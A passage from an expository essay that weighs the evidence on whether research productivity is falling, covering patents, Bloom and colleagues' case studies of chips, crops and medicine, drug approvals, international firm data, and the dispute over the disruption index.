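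### Why more patents per dollar can coexist with less growth per dollar

Patents per research dollar count new ideas, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure growth, which also depends on the existing stock of ideas. If patents per dollar rise by half while the stock of ideas doubles, the percentage growth in the stock that each dollar produces falls by a quarter.

The two results still conflict over how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the idea production function, if λ is 1 and patents are a fair count of ideas, new ideas per unit of research rise with technology only when β is below 1. Charles Jones estimates from American growth that β is about 3.

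Fort and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens after firms patent. They compared firms' five-year growth in sales per worker with growth in their stock of patents, adjusting for firm size and age. In 1977–82, when a firm's patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17, the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth in sales per worker that remained after accounting for patents fell steadily from the early 1990s and ended close to its level in the late 1970s.

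They also broke down total sales growth among patenting firms. Over 40 years, patents accounted for 19 of the 70 percentage points of growth, employment for 26 and everything else for 25. The contribution from everything else peaked at 19 points in 1987–92, partly because financial firms were added to the sales data. It later fell to −3 points in 2007–12 and was −1 in 2012–17.

Patents contributed between 1 and 4 points in each five-year period, with no upward trend, while real research spending almost tripled. So the growth that this method attributes to patents fell per research dollar. But the method may understate the contribution of patents, because it counts any growth that came from hiring people to make a new product as a contribution from employment.

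### Weaker growth from ideas, or weaker patents?

If patents are a fair measure of ideas, firms still find ideas but the economy gains less from them. Fort and colleagues suggest that inventions may spread less readily between firms, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. Some gains may also go unrecorded, since the sales data cover only American sites and many firms now manufacture abroad. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that a smaller gain from ideas would matter for forecasts about AI, because adding researchers would not remove the main constraint.

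Alternatively, a patent may now contain less invention than it used to. Wider patent law and more strategic filing would both have this effect. Asterisk reports that the 2025 version of Fort and colleagues' paper found that the average patent's stock-market value had fallen. The magazine takes this as a sign that markets reward good inventions less, but smaller inventions could also explain it.

The citation and breakthrough counts support the view that the quality of ideas has not fallen, although those measures have biases. The stable link between patents and firm growth also supports it, but less strongly than it appears to, because the test uses the percentage growth in each firm's own patents. A firm that goes from 10 trivial patents to 20 counts the same as one that goes from 10 important patents to 20, so the test could miss a new generation of firms that held only weaker patents.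 Fast-growing firms may also patent more simply because they have more money for lawyers.

Renewal data cannot settle the question, because an owner may let a patent lapse either when the invention is minor or when the market for it is poor. Measuring the inventions directly would be more useful. Engineers could judge how much each patent in random samples from the 1970s and the 2010s improved on existing technology, without being told the dates. Researchers could also count the patents protecting each product on a fixed list of new products. If the technical improvement per patent had held steady, researchers could then check whether other firms now adopt such improvements more slowly.

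Even that evidence would not measure inventors' ability, because their tools and the difficulty of their problems have changed too. If patents had become weaker, the cause might be lawyers and examiners rather than a decline in inventors' ability. Using patents per head to check intelligence trends, as some researchers have done with Dutch data, has the same problem.

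## Technical and economic progress per researcher

Some technologies have direct measures of progress, such as transistors per chip or corn harvested per acre, so we can track their progress without counting documents. Bloom and colleagues compared such measures with the research effort behind them and found that research productivity fell in almost every case. For computer chips, it fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

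### The calculation for computer chips

The calculation starts with a measurable outcome, the number of transistors on a chip, and converts it into a growth rate. Under Moore's law, which held for about half a century, this number doubles roughly every two years. That is a growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 35% a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues assume that this rate stayed constant from 1971 to 2014.

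"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers worldwide, then dividing each year's total by the average income of male American graduates. The resulting number of effective researchers rose 18-fold. Since chips kept improving at 35% a year, growth per effective researcher fell by a factor of 18.

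An 18-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years is slightly more than four halvings, or about one every ten years. The average annual decline is ln 18 ÷ 43 = 0.067, or nearly 7%.

The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. Many of these companies also make things other than processors, and when Bloom and colleagues counted each company's research spending in proportion to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, they found an 8-fold fall. A broader definition gave a 26-fold fall, and Intel's spending alone gave a 347-fold fall. The Intel figure mostly reflects the company's growth, because in 1971 it was a start-up with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. The blog Nintil suggests instead that Intel may have become worse at research, rather than ideas becoming harder to find.

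### Percentage growth or absolute gains

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) objects that the chip result depends on the unit of output. Measured in doublings, output per researcher fell 18-fold. But a doubling in 1971 added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while a doubling in 2014 added billions. If the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years for 43 years, the yearly gain grows by a factor of 2^21.5, or nearly 3 million. Dividing by 18 gives a 165,000-fold rise in transistors added per chip per researcher. Using actual transistor counts, Guzey and colleagues get a rise of about 64,000-fold.

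Growth economists use percentages partly because living standards in countries like the United States have grown by a fairly steady percentage for more than a century, and they want to know what sustains this growth. Percentages also let them test a common assumption. In Paul Romer's influential 1990 model, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and doubling their number doubles the rate. The chip data contradict this. Guzey and colleagues reply that hardly anyone believes the assumption, and quote a 2018 interview in which Romer accepted that some kind of diminishing returns must be at work.

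Another, more practical argument for percentages is that a 10% cut in the cost of computing saves customers 10% of their bill, however many transistors the chips contain. Percentages also suit the engineering, because a better manufacturing process shrinks every transistor at once. Guzey and colleagues themselves give the example of a design that needs 10% less area per transistor, which fits 11% more transistors on a chip of any size.

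The choice of percentage growth as the benchmark is easier to dispute in farming. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence* (2023) gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, while total agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Because yields went from about 100 to 150 bushels per acre, the annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. A growth economist would conclude that research productivity fell by a third, but a farmer who sells corn by the bushel might say that it did not fall at all. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on Bloom and colleagues' paper, also questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark.

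Bloom and colleagues replied to Guzey and colleagues that ideas have no natural unit, and said they measure percentage growth because rising living standards depend on it. They added that if research has to grow exponentially just to keep yields rising linearly, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

Switching from percentage growth to absolute gains multiplies the change in research productivity by the factor by which the technology has improved, so the choice of unit matters more for technologies that have improved more. The table shows the effect in three cases, with approximate figures in the last column. The corn figures count research on crop protection as well as on seeds.

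| Outcome | Improvement | Research productivity, using percentage growth | Research productivity, using absolute gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 1.2 million-fold | fell 18-fold | rose 64,000-fold |
| Corn yield, 1969–2009 | nearly 2-fold | fell 12-fold | fell 6-fold |
| US total factor productivity, 1930s–2000s | 3-fold | fell 41-fold | fell 14-fold |

The choice of unit reverses the result for chips but only reduces the decline for corn and the whole economy. The decline for corn differs from Clancy's example because Bloom and colleagues estimate that research directed at corn rose fivefold, while agricultural research as a whole grew much less.

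The chip figures, an 18-fold fall by one measure and a 64,000-fold rise by another, come from growth in the technology and in research budgets, so they don't measure how much engineers' ability changed.

Chips also show why a fast decline in research productivity need not mean that a field is running out of ideas. The exponent β in the idea production function measures how much harder research becomes as technology improves, rather than as time passes. For chips, research productivity fell by 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore raised the research needed to sustain the same growth rate by only about 15% (2^0.2 = 1.15). For the whole economy, β is about 3, so doubling total factor productivity raises the required research eightfold. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because density doubled so often. Bloom and colleagues think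 companies kept expanding research despite the falling returns because better chips were useful in many other industries.

### Crops, diseases and companies

The same method applies to crops. The outcome is the harvest per acre of American farmland, and the input is public and private spending on improving yields, divided by graduates' wages. Across corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year.

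For medicine, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by lower death rates from a disease. They multiplied the disease's share of all deaths by the years of life lost per death and by the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes a fifth of deaths and 15 years of life are lost per death, a 1% fall in its death rate saves 0.2 × 15 × 0.01 = 0.03 years per person, or 30 years per 1,000 people. Research spending on individual diseases is hard to establish, so they measured research effort by the number of medical papers about the disease.

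The table gives the average yearly change in research productivity. For crops, the narrow definition of research covers only breeding and genetic modification, while the broad one adds protection against weeds and pests. For diseases, the narrow definition covers only papers on clinical trials, while the broad one covers all papers.

| Outcome | Period | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
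| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | −6.2% |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | −4.4% |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | +1.3% |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | −3.3% |
| Life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | −5.1% | −0.6% |
| Life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | −6.8% |
| Life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | −3.7% |

The medical results are the weakest because they depend on a paper representing a fixed amount of research. Years of life saved per paper would fall if scientists split their work into more papers or journals published more small trials, even if medical research stayed just as productive. For all cancers, the decline nearly disappears under the broad definition.

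Guzey and colleagues also found that Bloom and colleagues used the death rate in the whole population for heart disease but the death rate among diagnosed patients for cancer, so researchers get credit for prevention only in the heart disease figures. Bloom and colleagues explain in a code comment that they switched measures for cancer after noticing that breast cancer deaths had risen between 1975 and the early 1990s, probably because people were surviving other diseases long enough to get cancer. The explanation is reasonable, but the switch makes the cancer and heart disease figures hard to compare.

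Guzey and colleagues also complain that Bloom and colleagues measured life expectancy in absolute years and crop yields in percentages, although both had grown roughly linearly. The inconsistency is real but has little effect on the medical results. American life expectancy rises by about 1.8 years a decade, or about 7% over three decades, so measuring it in percentages would have made the declines only about 7% larger.

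To check whether these cases were typical, Bloom and colleagues examined publicly traded American companies from 1980 onward. They calculated research productivity by dividing each company's average growth over a decade by its effective number of researchers, then compared successive decades. Among companies with data for three decades, research productivity fell by 11.1% a year when they measured growth by sales, 9.2% by market value, 14.5% by employment and 4.5% by sales per worker. It rose at only 12% of the companies in the sales comparison.

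The analysis left out decades in which a company shrank, on the grounds that research does not cause negative growth. Setting low and negative growth rates to 1% instead of dropping them produced a similar decline. A more basic problem is that successful companies usually grow more slowly in percentage terms as they get bigger, so following the same companies for 30 years mixes any change in research with the effects of age. Fort and colleagues' patent data also show that listed companies are not typical.

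### Mature technologies and new ones

Bloom and colleagues chose cases for which they could find data on both results and research effort. Technologies with decades of such data are old, and improvements to them may well get harder to find. But a new technology can meet the same need, as cars did when they replaced horses. Guzey and colleagues point out that a researcher working a century earlier might have studied mechanical gears or electromechanical relays, without knowing that transistors would replace them. In an interview they quote, Bloom agreed that progress in any one area eventually slows, and said the question was whether enough new fields appear to make up for it.

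The cancer data offer some support for the view that research in a young field may become easier before it becomes harder. The years of life saved per paper rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985, each published clinical trial saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people, but by 2006 each saved just over one.

The case studies test a defence of older growth models. In 1995, Charles Jones pointed out that American research had expanded enormously without speeding up growth. Some economists defended the models by arguing that researchers were spread over more products. Suppose an economy goes from 100 products to 1,000, with ten researchers working on each product throughout. If every product keeps improving at 2% a year, the economy's productivity also grows at 2%, even though there are ten times as many researchers. Research productivity then falls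 tenfold for the economy as a whole without falling for any single product. The chip and crop studies count against this defence, because the research effort devoted to the same product rose greatly.

Bloom and colleagues answer the objection about new fields with figures for the whole economy, where new industries count as much as old ones. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.8% a year in the 1930s and 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Growth therefore fell by a factor of 1.8 while research effort rose 23-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41 (23 × 1.8), or a little over 5% a year. At that rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

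Productivity growth has stayed far below the roughly 42% a year that a 23-fold increase in research effort should have produced if new fields had fully made up for the exhaustion of old ones. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that all the additional researchers might have worked on improving existing products, while the number looking for entirely new ones stayed the same. The search for new products could then be as productive as ever. They think this is unlikely because no growth model explains why the number of researchers looking for new products would stay constant as the population grew.

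*Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, a website for people who study technological progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone does not imply stagnation. Growth can continue as long as research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

### Total factor productivity as a measure of ideas

The economy-wide result also depends on whether total factor productivity is a good measure of new technology, and Guzey and colleagues argue that it is a terrible one. In official statistics, US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. The formula gives negative research productivity for this period, which would imply that research had reduced the level of technology. In Italy, total factor productivity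 was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although national income per person had doubled.

Recessions, badly run companies and changes in what people buy can all reduce total factor productivity. Clancy cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to higher spending on services and to workers moving house less often.

National income also leaves out most of the value of free goods. Wikipedia has far more articles and readers than *Encyclopaedia Britannica* ever had, but *Britannica*'s sales counted towards national income and Wikipedia has hardly any sales. Guzey and colleagues therefore think the statistics miss most of what the internet has contributed.

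These are good reasons not to read total factor productivity as a yearly record of invention, but they are much weaker as explanations for a 41-fold fall. If true growth from 2000 to 2014 was 3% a year instead of 1%, research productivity still fell about 14-fold. Errors in the statistics matter more over shorter periods. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, the measured fall was only 1.7-fold, and all of it could be due to error if official figures missed two-fifths of true growth in the 2000s.

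### Wages, irrelevant research and spillovers

Dividing research spending by wages gives an effective number of researchers, which doesn't grow just because the country gets richer. In Clancy's example, scientists' pay and an industry's research budget both quadruple between 1950 and 2000, so this number stays the same. Without the adjustment, research productivity would appear to fall even if the same number of scientists sustained the same growth.

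The adjustment works less well if pay does not reflect ability. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers. In 1976, Hewlett-Packard paid him $25,000 a year, only about a fifth more than the average male graduate earned. Suppose ten brilliant engineers leave the chip industry, and employers replace them with 1,000 ordinary ones, each paid a fifth as much. Spending on salaries rises 20-fold, and so does measured research effort, even if the new engineers produce no more ideas than the old ones.

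Guzey and colleagues then looked for assumptions that would overturn the chip result. They started from the 8-fold increase in research effort that Bloom and colleagues got from their narrow definition, and halved it by assuming that half of semiconductor research now concerns products that do not need denser chips, such as sensors and solar cells. Next they assumed that a loss of talent to software companies had made the average researcher a quarter as productive, which eliminated the remaining increase. Finally, they assumed that ageing, bureaucratic companies had made research twice as hard to carry out. Together, these assumptions imply that chip ideas had become twice as easy to find.

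Only the first step, from 18 to 8, uses measured data. The assumption about talent has the largest effect, but it is based on a study of mathematically gifted young people, not chip engineers. The assumption about irrelevant research is more convincing. In 2014, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia accounted for about 102,000 of Bloom and colleagues' effective researchers, but these companies design chips and pay others to manufacture them. Removing irrelevant research could reduce the 18-fold fall to about 4-fold. Bloom and colleagues asked their critics whether they really believed that the number of constant-quality researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues do not, and call constant effort implausible. Both groups therefore accept that there was a fall, but they disagree about its size.

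Spillovers, the use of ideas from other fields, cause a different kind of error. A discovery in materials science might improve chips without any research spending by the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues point out that such help raises measured research productivity, so it could explain a decline only if there was more of it in the early years, and they know of no evidence that there was. Spillovers also make it difficult to credit results to the right researchers. Bloom and colleagues left out gene sequencing partly because cheaper computing had contributed so much to its progress, and Guzey and colleagues reply that computers must have helped chipmakers too.

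In agriculture, some research only prevents losses. Weeds and insects evolve resistance to the chemicals farmers use, so yields would fall if research stopped. If resistance spread faster than before, yields could grow more slowly even as researchers invented more. However, Clancy reports that the slowdown in American agriculture extends beyond yields and that pests and climate change do not easily explain it.

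### New drugs per dollar

Drug development provides another long series, which does not depend on percentage growth. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved in the United States by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* recounts that the number of drugs per billion dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, which amounts to about a hundredfold fall by 2010. Scannell and colleagues called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

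Bloom and colleagues found a smaller decline when they divided spending by wages. From 1970 to 2007, new drugs per effective researcher fell 11-fold. Approvals then increased, and by 2014 the decline since 1970 had narrowed to 5-fold.

The amount of progress that a new drug represents also varies. Old medicines stay on the market and become cheap when their patents expire, so a new one has to improve on everything doctors can already prescribe. Few other industries compete with their own past work to the same extent. If a good drug for high blood pressure costs a few cents a pill, a slightly better one may not be worth developing.

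The long decline in drugs per dollar ended around 2010. According to the OECD's essay collection *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, the number has since risen modestly, while the number of patients eligible for each new drug has fallen. The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*, reports 50 approvals for 2024. Drugs for rare diseases can be extremely valuable to patients, but with a shift towards them, a rise in approvals does not imply a proportional gain in public health.

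Financial returns have also improved. The consultancy Deloitte estimates in *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* that the expected return on drug companies' research rose from 4.3% in 2023 to 7.0% in 2025, largely because of drugs for obesity, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease. But a few very profitable drugs can raise returns without increasing the number of drugs per dollar.

Companies also have far more drugs in development than they used to. The data company Citeline counted 5,995 in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. The total fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, the first fall since the mid-1990s, although part of the drop comes from a change in how Citeline collects data. Approvals have not grown nearly as fast as the pipeline, so the recovery since 2010 has made up for only a small part of the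 earlier decline.

### Germany, China and Japan

Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the company-level method to Germany and China. The OECD's *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* summarises their results. For Germany, they used an innovation survey that covers many small private companies. Of the 64,902 companies surveyed between 1992 and 2017, 1,121 had enough data to compare two decades. Effective research grew by 3.3% a year and research productivity fell by 5.2% a year, close to the rate of decline for the American economy as a whole.

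In China, Boeing and Hünermund studied 516 companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, using data from 2001 to 2019. Research effort grew by 21.9% a year, while research productivity fell by 23.8% a year, halving about every three years. Companies were expanding research from a small base and had already made the easy gains from copying foreign technology, so the decline does not show that researchers became less able. When Boeing and Hünermund compared only the early and late 2010s, the decline was 7.3% a year.

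The method cannot distinguish a company that grows by inventing something from one that takes customers from a rival. It also counts growth from ideas that companies pick up from others without paying for them. If Chinese companies found less to copy as they caught up, their growth per researcher would fall even if their own research was as good as before.

In Japan, most of the decline came from slower growth rather than more research. Miyagawa reports in *Declining R&D efficiency* that total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew by 1.80% a year in 2000–10 and 0.85% a year in 2010–18, while effective research was only about 5% higher in the second period. Growth per unit of research therefore fell by about 55%. A version using patents instead of economic growth showed a 44% fall between 1996–2005 and 2006–15.

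An earlier study, Miyagawa and Ishikawa's *On the Decline of R&D Efficiency* (2019), found less clear results. It compared 1996–2005 with 2006–15 and found that R&D efficiency in manufacturing fell in all the advanced countries examined, most in the United States and least in Japan. But the later period included 2009, when the financial crisis sharply reduced productivity. Without 2009, the Japanese data showed a rise in total factor productivity growth per unit of research in most manufacturing industries. A statistical test also did not confirm a decline in Japanese manufacturing, though the evidence for a decline in information services was stronger.

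Japan has spent about 3% of its national income on research for more than two decades, but its economy has grown little. In *Japan's Innovation Challenge*, Bahar, Gadgin Matha and colleagues (2026) look for the explanation in how Japan divides its research among industries and technologies. Capable researchers can produce little growth if their employers assign them to products with limited room for improvement.

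## Measures of how new and how important research is

Counts of papers and patents give equal weight to a landmark and a trivial result. The best-known attempt to tell them apart is the disruption index, or CD index (for consolidation and disruption). *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) found that the average score of scientific papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. It was the preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in 2023. In August 2026 *Nature* published a critique that attributes much of the decline to faulty data, and a reply in which Park and colleagues maintain that the decline is real.

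### How the disruption index works

The index relies on an assumption about how researchers cite. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the work it built on. If it extends earlier work, they will tend to cite both. Take all the papers that appear in the five years after the paper of interest, and let F be the number that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

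CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The result lies between −1 (fully consolidating) and 1 (fully disruptive). If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with one of its references, and 12 cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/20 = 0.2. If only two papers had cited the references alone, the score would have been 4/10 = 0.4, although the new paper had received the same citations. The index therefore depends partly on how popular the older literature remains.

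An important paper can have a low score. Park and colleagues compare two Nobel-winning papers that each received over a hundred citations within five years. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA replaced rival models and scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper used established theorems to build a method for calculating electronic structure, and scores −0.22.

The preprint covers 25 million papers from the Web of Science and 3.5 million American patents, and repeats the main analysis on 20 million papers from four other databases. The published version covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in total. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage declines.

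| Field | Period | Average score at start | Average score at end | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers: social sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers: physical sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents: computers and communications | 1980–2010 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents: drugs and medicine | 1980–2010 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Most of the decline came early. Patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005, and scores in the life and physical sciences have fallen only modestly since about 1980. Park and colleagues found the same downward trend among Nobel-winning papers and in leading journals such as *Science*, so they doubt that a growing number of poor papers explains the decline.

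They also looked for signs of decline in the wording of titles. In paper titles, the ratio of different words to total words fell by 76.5% to 88%, depending on the field. But this ratio tends to fall as the number of titles grows, because common words recur, so the drop is weak evidence unless one compares equal numbers of titles. The most common verbs also changed, from words like "produce" and "determine" to words like "improve" and "use".

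### Records without references

If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero. A single citation then gives the paper a score of F/F = 1, the maximum. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents in Park and colleagues' data, between 4% and 5% of each, had a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published histograms, but the averages included them.

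A small number of papers with no recorded references can produce a large decline in the average score if they are concentrated in the early years. Suppose that 40% of the papers from 1945 have no recorded references and score 1, while the rest score 0.02. The average is 0.41. If only 2% of the papers from 2010 lack recorded references and the rest still score 0.02, the average falls by 90%, to 0.04, only because the database has improved.

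When Holst and colleagues removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. This test removes too much, because it also drops any papers that got the top score by making their references obsolete. A better test keeps those papers and adjusts only for having no recorded references. When Holst and colleagues did this, the decline again vanished for papers in their graphs and shrank for patents.

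They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations. The average score fell almost as much in the shuffled data as in the real data, since a paper with no recorded references still has none after the shuffle.

Holst and colleagues checked samples of 100 papers and 100 patents against the original documents to see whether the references were really missing. They found references in 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents. For papers they had to use SciSciNet, an open database, because the Web of Science is proprietary. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, looked up the same papers in the Web of Science and found 48 of them, 45 with their references properly recorded. The check of papers is therefore better evidence about SciSciNet than about the original study.

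Park and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could classify were not research. These records included editorials, obituaries, book reviews and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which were published without references. But Holst and colleagues got much the same result when they removed the top-scoring papers from the Web of Science data, so the faults of SciSciNet do not refute the criticism.

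### How much of the decline survives

Park and colleagues then reanalyzed the original data using their critics' adjustment for records without references. The average score still fell by 0.082 for papers from 1945 to 2010 and by 0.155 for patents from 1980 to 2010. Both declines are highly statistically significant.

The unadjusted declines in the table above are 0.36 and 0.48 for papers, and 0.24 and 0.35 for patents. Roughly a fifth of the decline for papers therefore remains after adjustment, and about half of the decline for patents. The comparison is only approximate, because the adjusted model also controls for team size, the number of references and other changes in publishing.

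Both sides can cite these figures. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Holst works, announced that almost the entire measured decline in disruption disappears, but added that this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, stressed that the remaining decline is as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. That gap is only about 0.09, because average papers score 0.04 and laureates' papers score 0.13. Most papers score so close to zero that adding 0.08 to a median paper's score would put it above 93% of the others. Holst and colleagues softened their title for publication to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption".

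Longer reference lists may explain some of what remains. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) that when a paper lists more references, more later papers cite at least one of them, which raises R and pushes the score towards zero. If the paper in the first example had listed more references, and 24 papers instead of 12 had cited only those, its score would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.125. In a simulation with growing reference lists, the average score fell as far and as fast as it had in real data.

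In their follow-up, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), papers with 20 authors scored 0.25 lower than papers with one author on a normalised version of the index. After the researchers accounted for citations and the length of reference lists, the 20-author papers scored 0.04 higher. According to The Economist, the group's reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

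Park and colleagues had tried to rule this out. They controlled for the number of references in their models and still found a decline with versions of the index designed to correct for it. In their reply they also used a version that leaves out R, which fell in the real data but stayed flat when they shuffled the citations. The flat result is weak evidence, because in a shuffled network of millions of papers, hardly any paper cites both another paper and one of its references, so the score stays close to 1 however long the reference lists become.

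Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, argue that the patent data also omit many citations, including references to older patents. A patent from 1980 that cited ten earlier patents might appear with only two, which would make it look more disruptive. The adjustment for records with no references cannot correct this, so even the half of the patent decline that remains after it may be too large.

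The number of studies that report a decline overstates the evidence for one. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory that Park, Leahey and Funk helped to write, lists nearly 100 of them, but many use the same index on overlapping data. The list also includes Holst and colleagues' critique, because the yearly trend in their adjusted model is still negative. Studies that don't use citation data are more useful. One of them, on physics and the social sciences, found that turnover in the fields' core concepts had fallen by about 16%.

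Holst and colleagues have published a further response online. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, take neither side and point out that open data would have made the claims much easier to check. Curry (2026) reports in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was still not fully resolved by late October, and quotes Funk's admission that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure". On the present evidence, the 90% decline for papers is mostly an artefact. A much smaller decline probably remains, but nobody has shown how much of it reflects the content of research.

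### Attention in crowded fields

Citations can be more informative when they are used to study attention itself. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they calculated how unequally citations were distributed and how closely the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers matched the previous year's.

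In years when a field published more papers, citations were more concentrated and the list of most-cited papers changed less. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. New papers in large fields rarely became highly cited, and those that did seldom got there by gradually gaining readers.

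Chu and Evans suggest that researchers faced with too many new papers rely on well-known ones, so a good idea may go unnoticed no matter how able its author is. Their supplement acknowledges that they cannot rule out another explanation, that fields grow as they get older. A young field tries many approaches, settles on a productive one, and then attracts more researchers. In that case, its most-cited papers would stop changing because the field had found a good foundation, and the large number of new papers would also be a result of that.

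### Comparing Nobel-winning discoveries

Another approach is to ask scientists. In 2018 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen showed physicists, chemists and life scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* gives the example of comparing giant magnetoresistance, which won the prize in 2007, with the Compton effect, which won in 1927. A decade's score is the probability that scientists would choose a discovery made in it over one from another decade.

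Physicists gave the highest scores to the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, and lower ones to the 1970s and 1980s. In chemistry and the life sciences, later discoveries scored about the same as earlier ones or slightly higher. Collison and Nielsen concluded that progress was barely as fast as in the past, despite a vast increase in the time and money spent on research.

The series stops at the end of the 1980s. *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), Marginal Revolution's extract from Collison and Nielsen's article in *The Atlantic*, explains that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the physics prize by then. They regard this as a bad sign for recent physics. Clancy adds that about 90% of Nobel prizes before the 1970s went to papers from the previous 20 years, compared with around 50% by 2015.

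A longer wait for a prize could equally mean that scientists are making good discoveries faster than the committee rewards them. If a field produces two prizeworthy discoveries a year and the committee rewards only one, the queue grows even if the discoveries keep getting better.

This survey measures the quality of research more directly than citation counts do, but its scores reflect reputation as well as importance. Physicists learn about the neutron in their first textbooks, and newer discoveries have had less time to prove useful. The survey also compares only prizewinning discoveries. If importance were largely a matter of luck, the best discovery among 10,000 researchers should usually beat the best among 1,000, so scores that stayed flat as the field grew would suggest that discoveries of a given importance had become rarer per researcher.

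### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

Patent citations are little use for the nineteenth century, because the US patent office did not record them consistently until after 1947, as the American Economic Association notes. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) instead compare the wording of patents, which lets them study patents from as early as 1840. Fort and colleagues used their measure of breakthrough patents.

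In effect, a patent's score is its similarity to later patents divided by its similarity to earlier ones. If its average similarity is 0.06 to later patents and 0.02 to earlier ones, it scores 3. An equally unusual patent that nobody follows might average 0.02 for both and score 1. Kelly and colleagues call the highest-scoring patents breakthroughs and count them by year.

The counts rise and fall in waves instead of declining steadily. Electricity and transport drove the wave of the 1880s, chemicals and electricity drove the wave of the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications drove the wave after 1980. According to Poets&Quants (2019), a news site about business schools, the researchers consider the latest wave comparable to the earlier ones.

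The measure uses descriptions of the inventions, so changes in citation habits affect it less. But it still depends on what later inventors do and on how lawyers write. A new term such as "internet" can make early patents in a field look influential even if later inventors learned nothing from them. Extending patents to software probably also enlarged the latest wave.

A count of breakthroughs is also not a rate per researcher, so it can show a boom while breakthroughs per researcher fall. If there were as many breakthroughs per American around 2000 as in the 1930s, breakthroughs per effective researcher would have fallen by a factor of about ten, because the population had roughly doubled while research effort had grown 23-fold by Bloom and colleagues' estimate.

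### The same number of landmarks among more researchers

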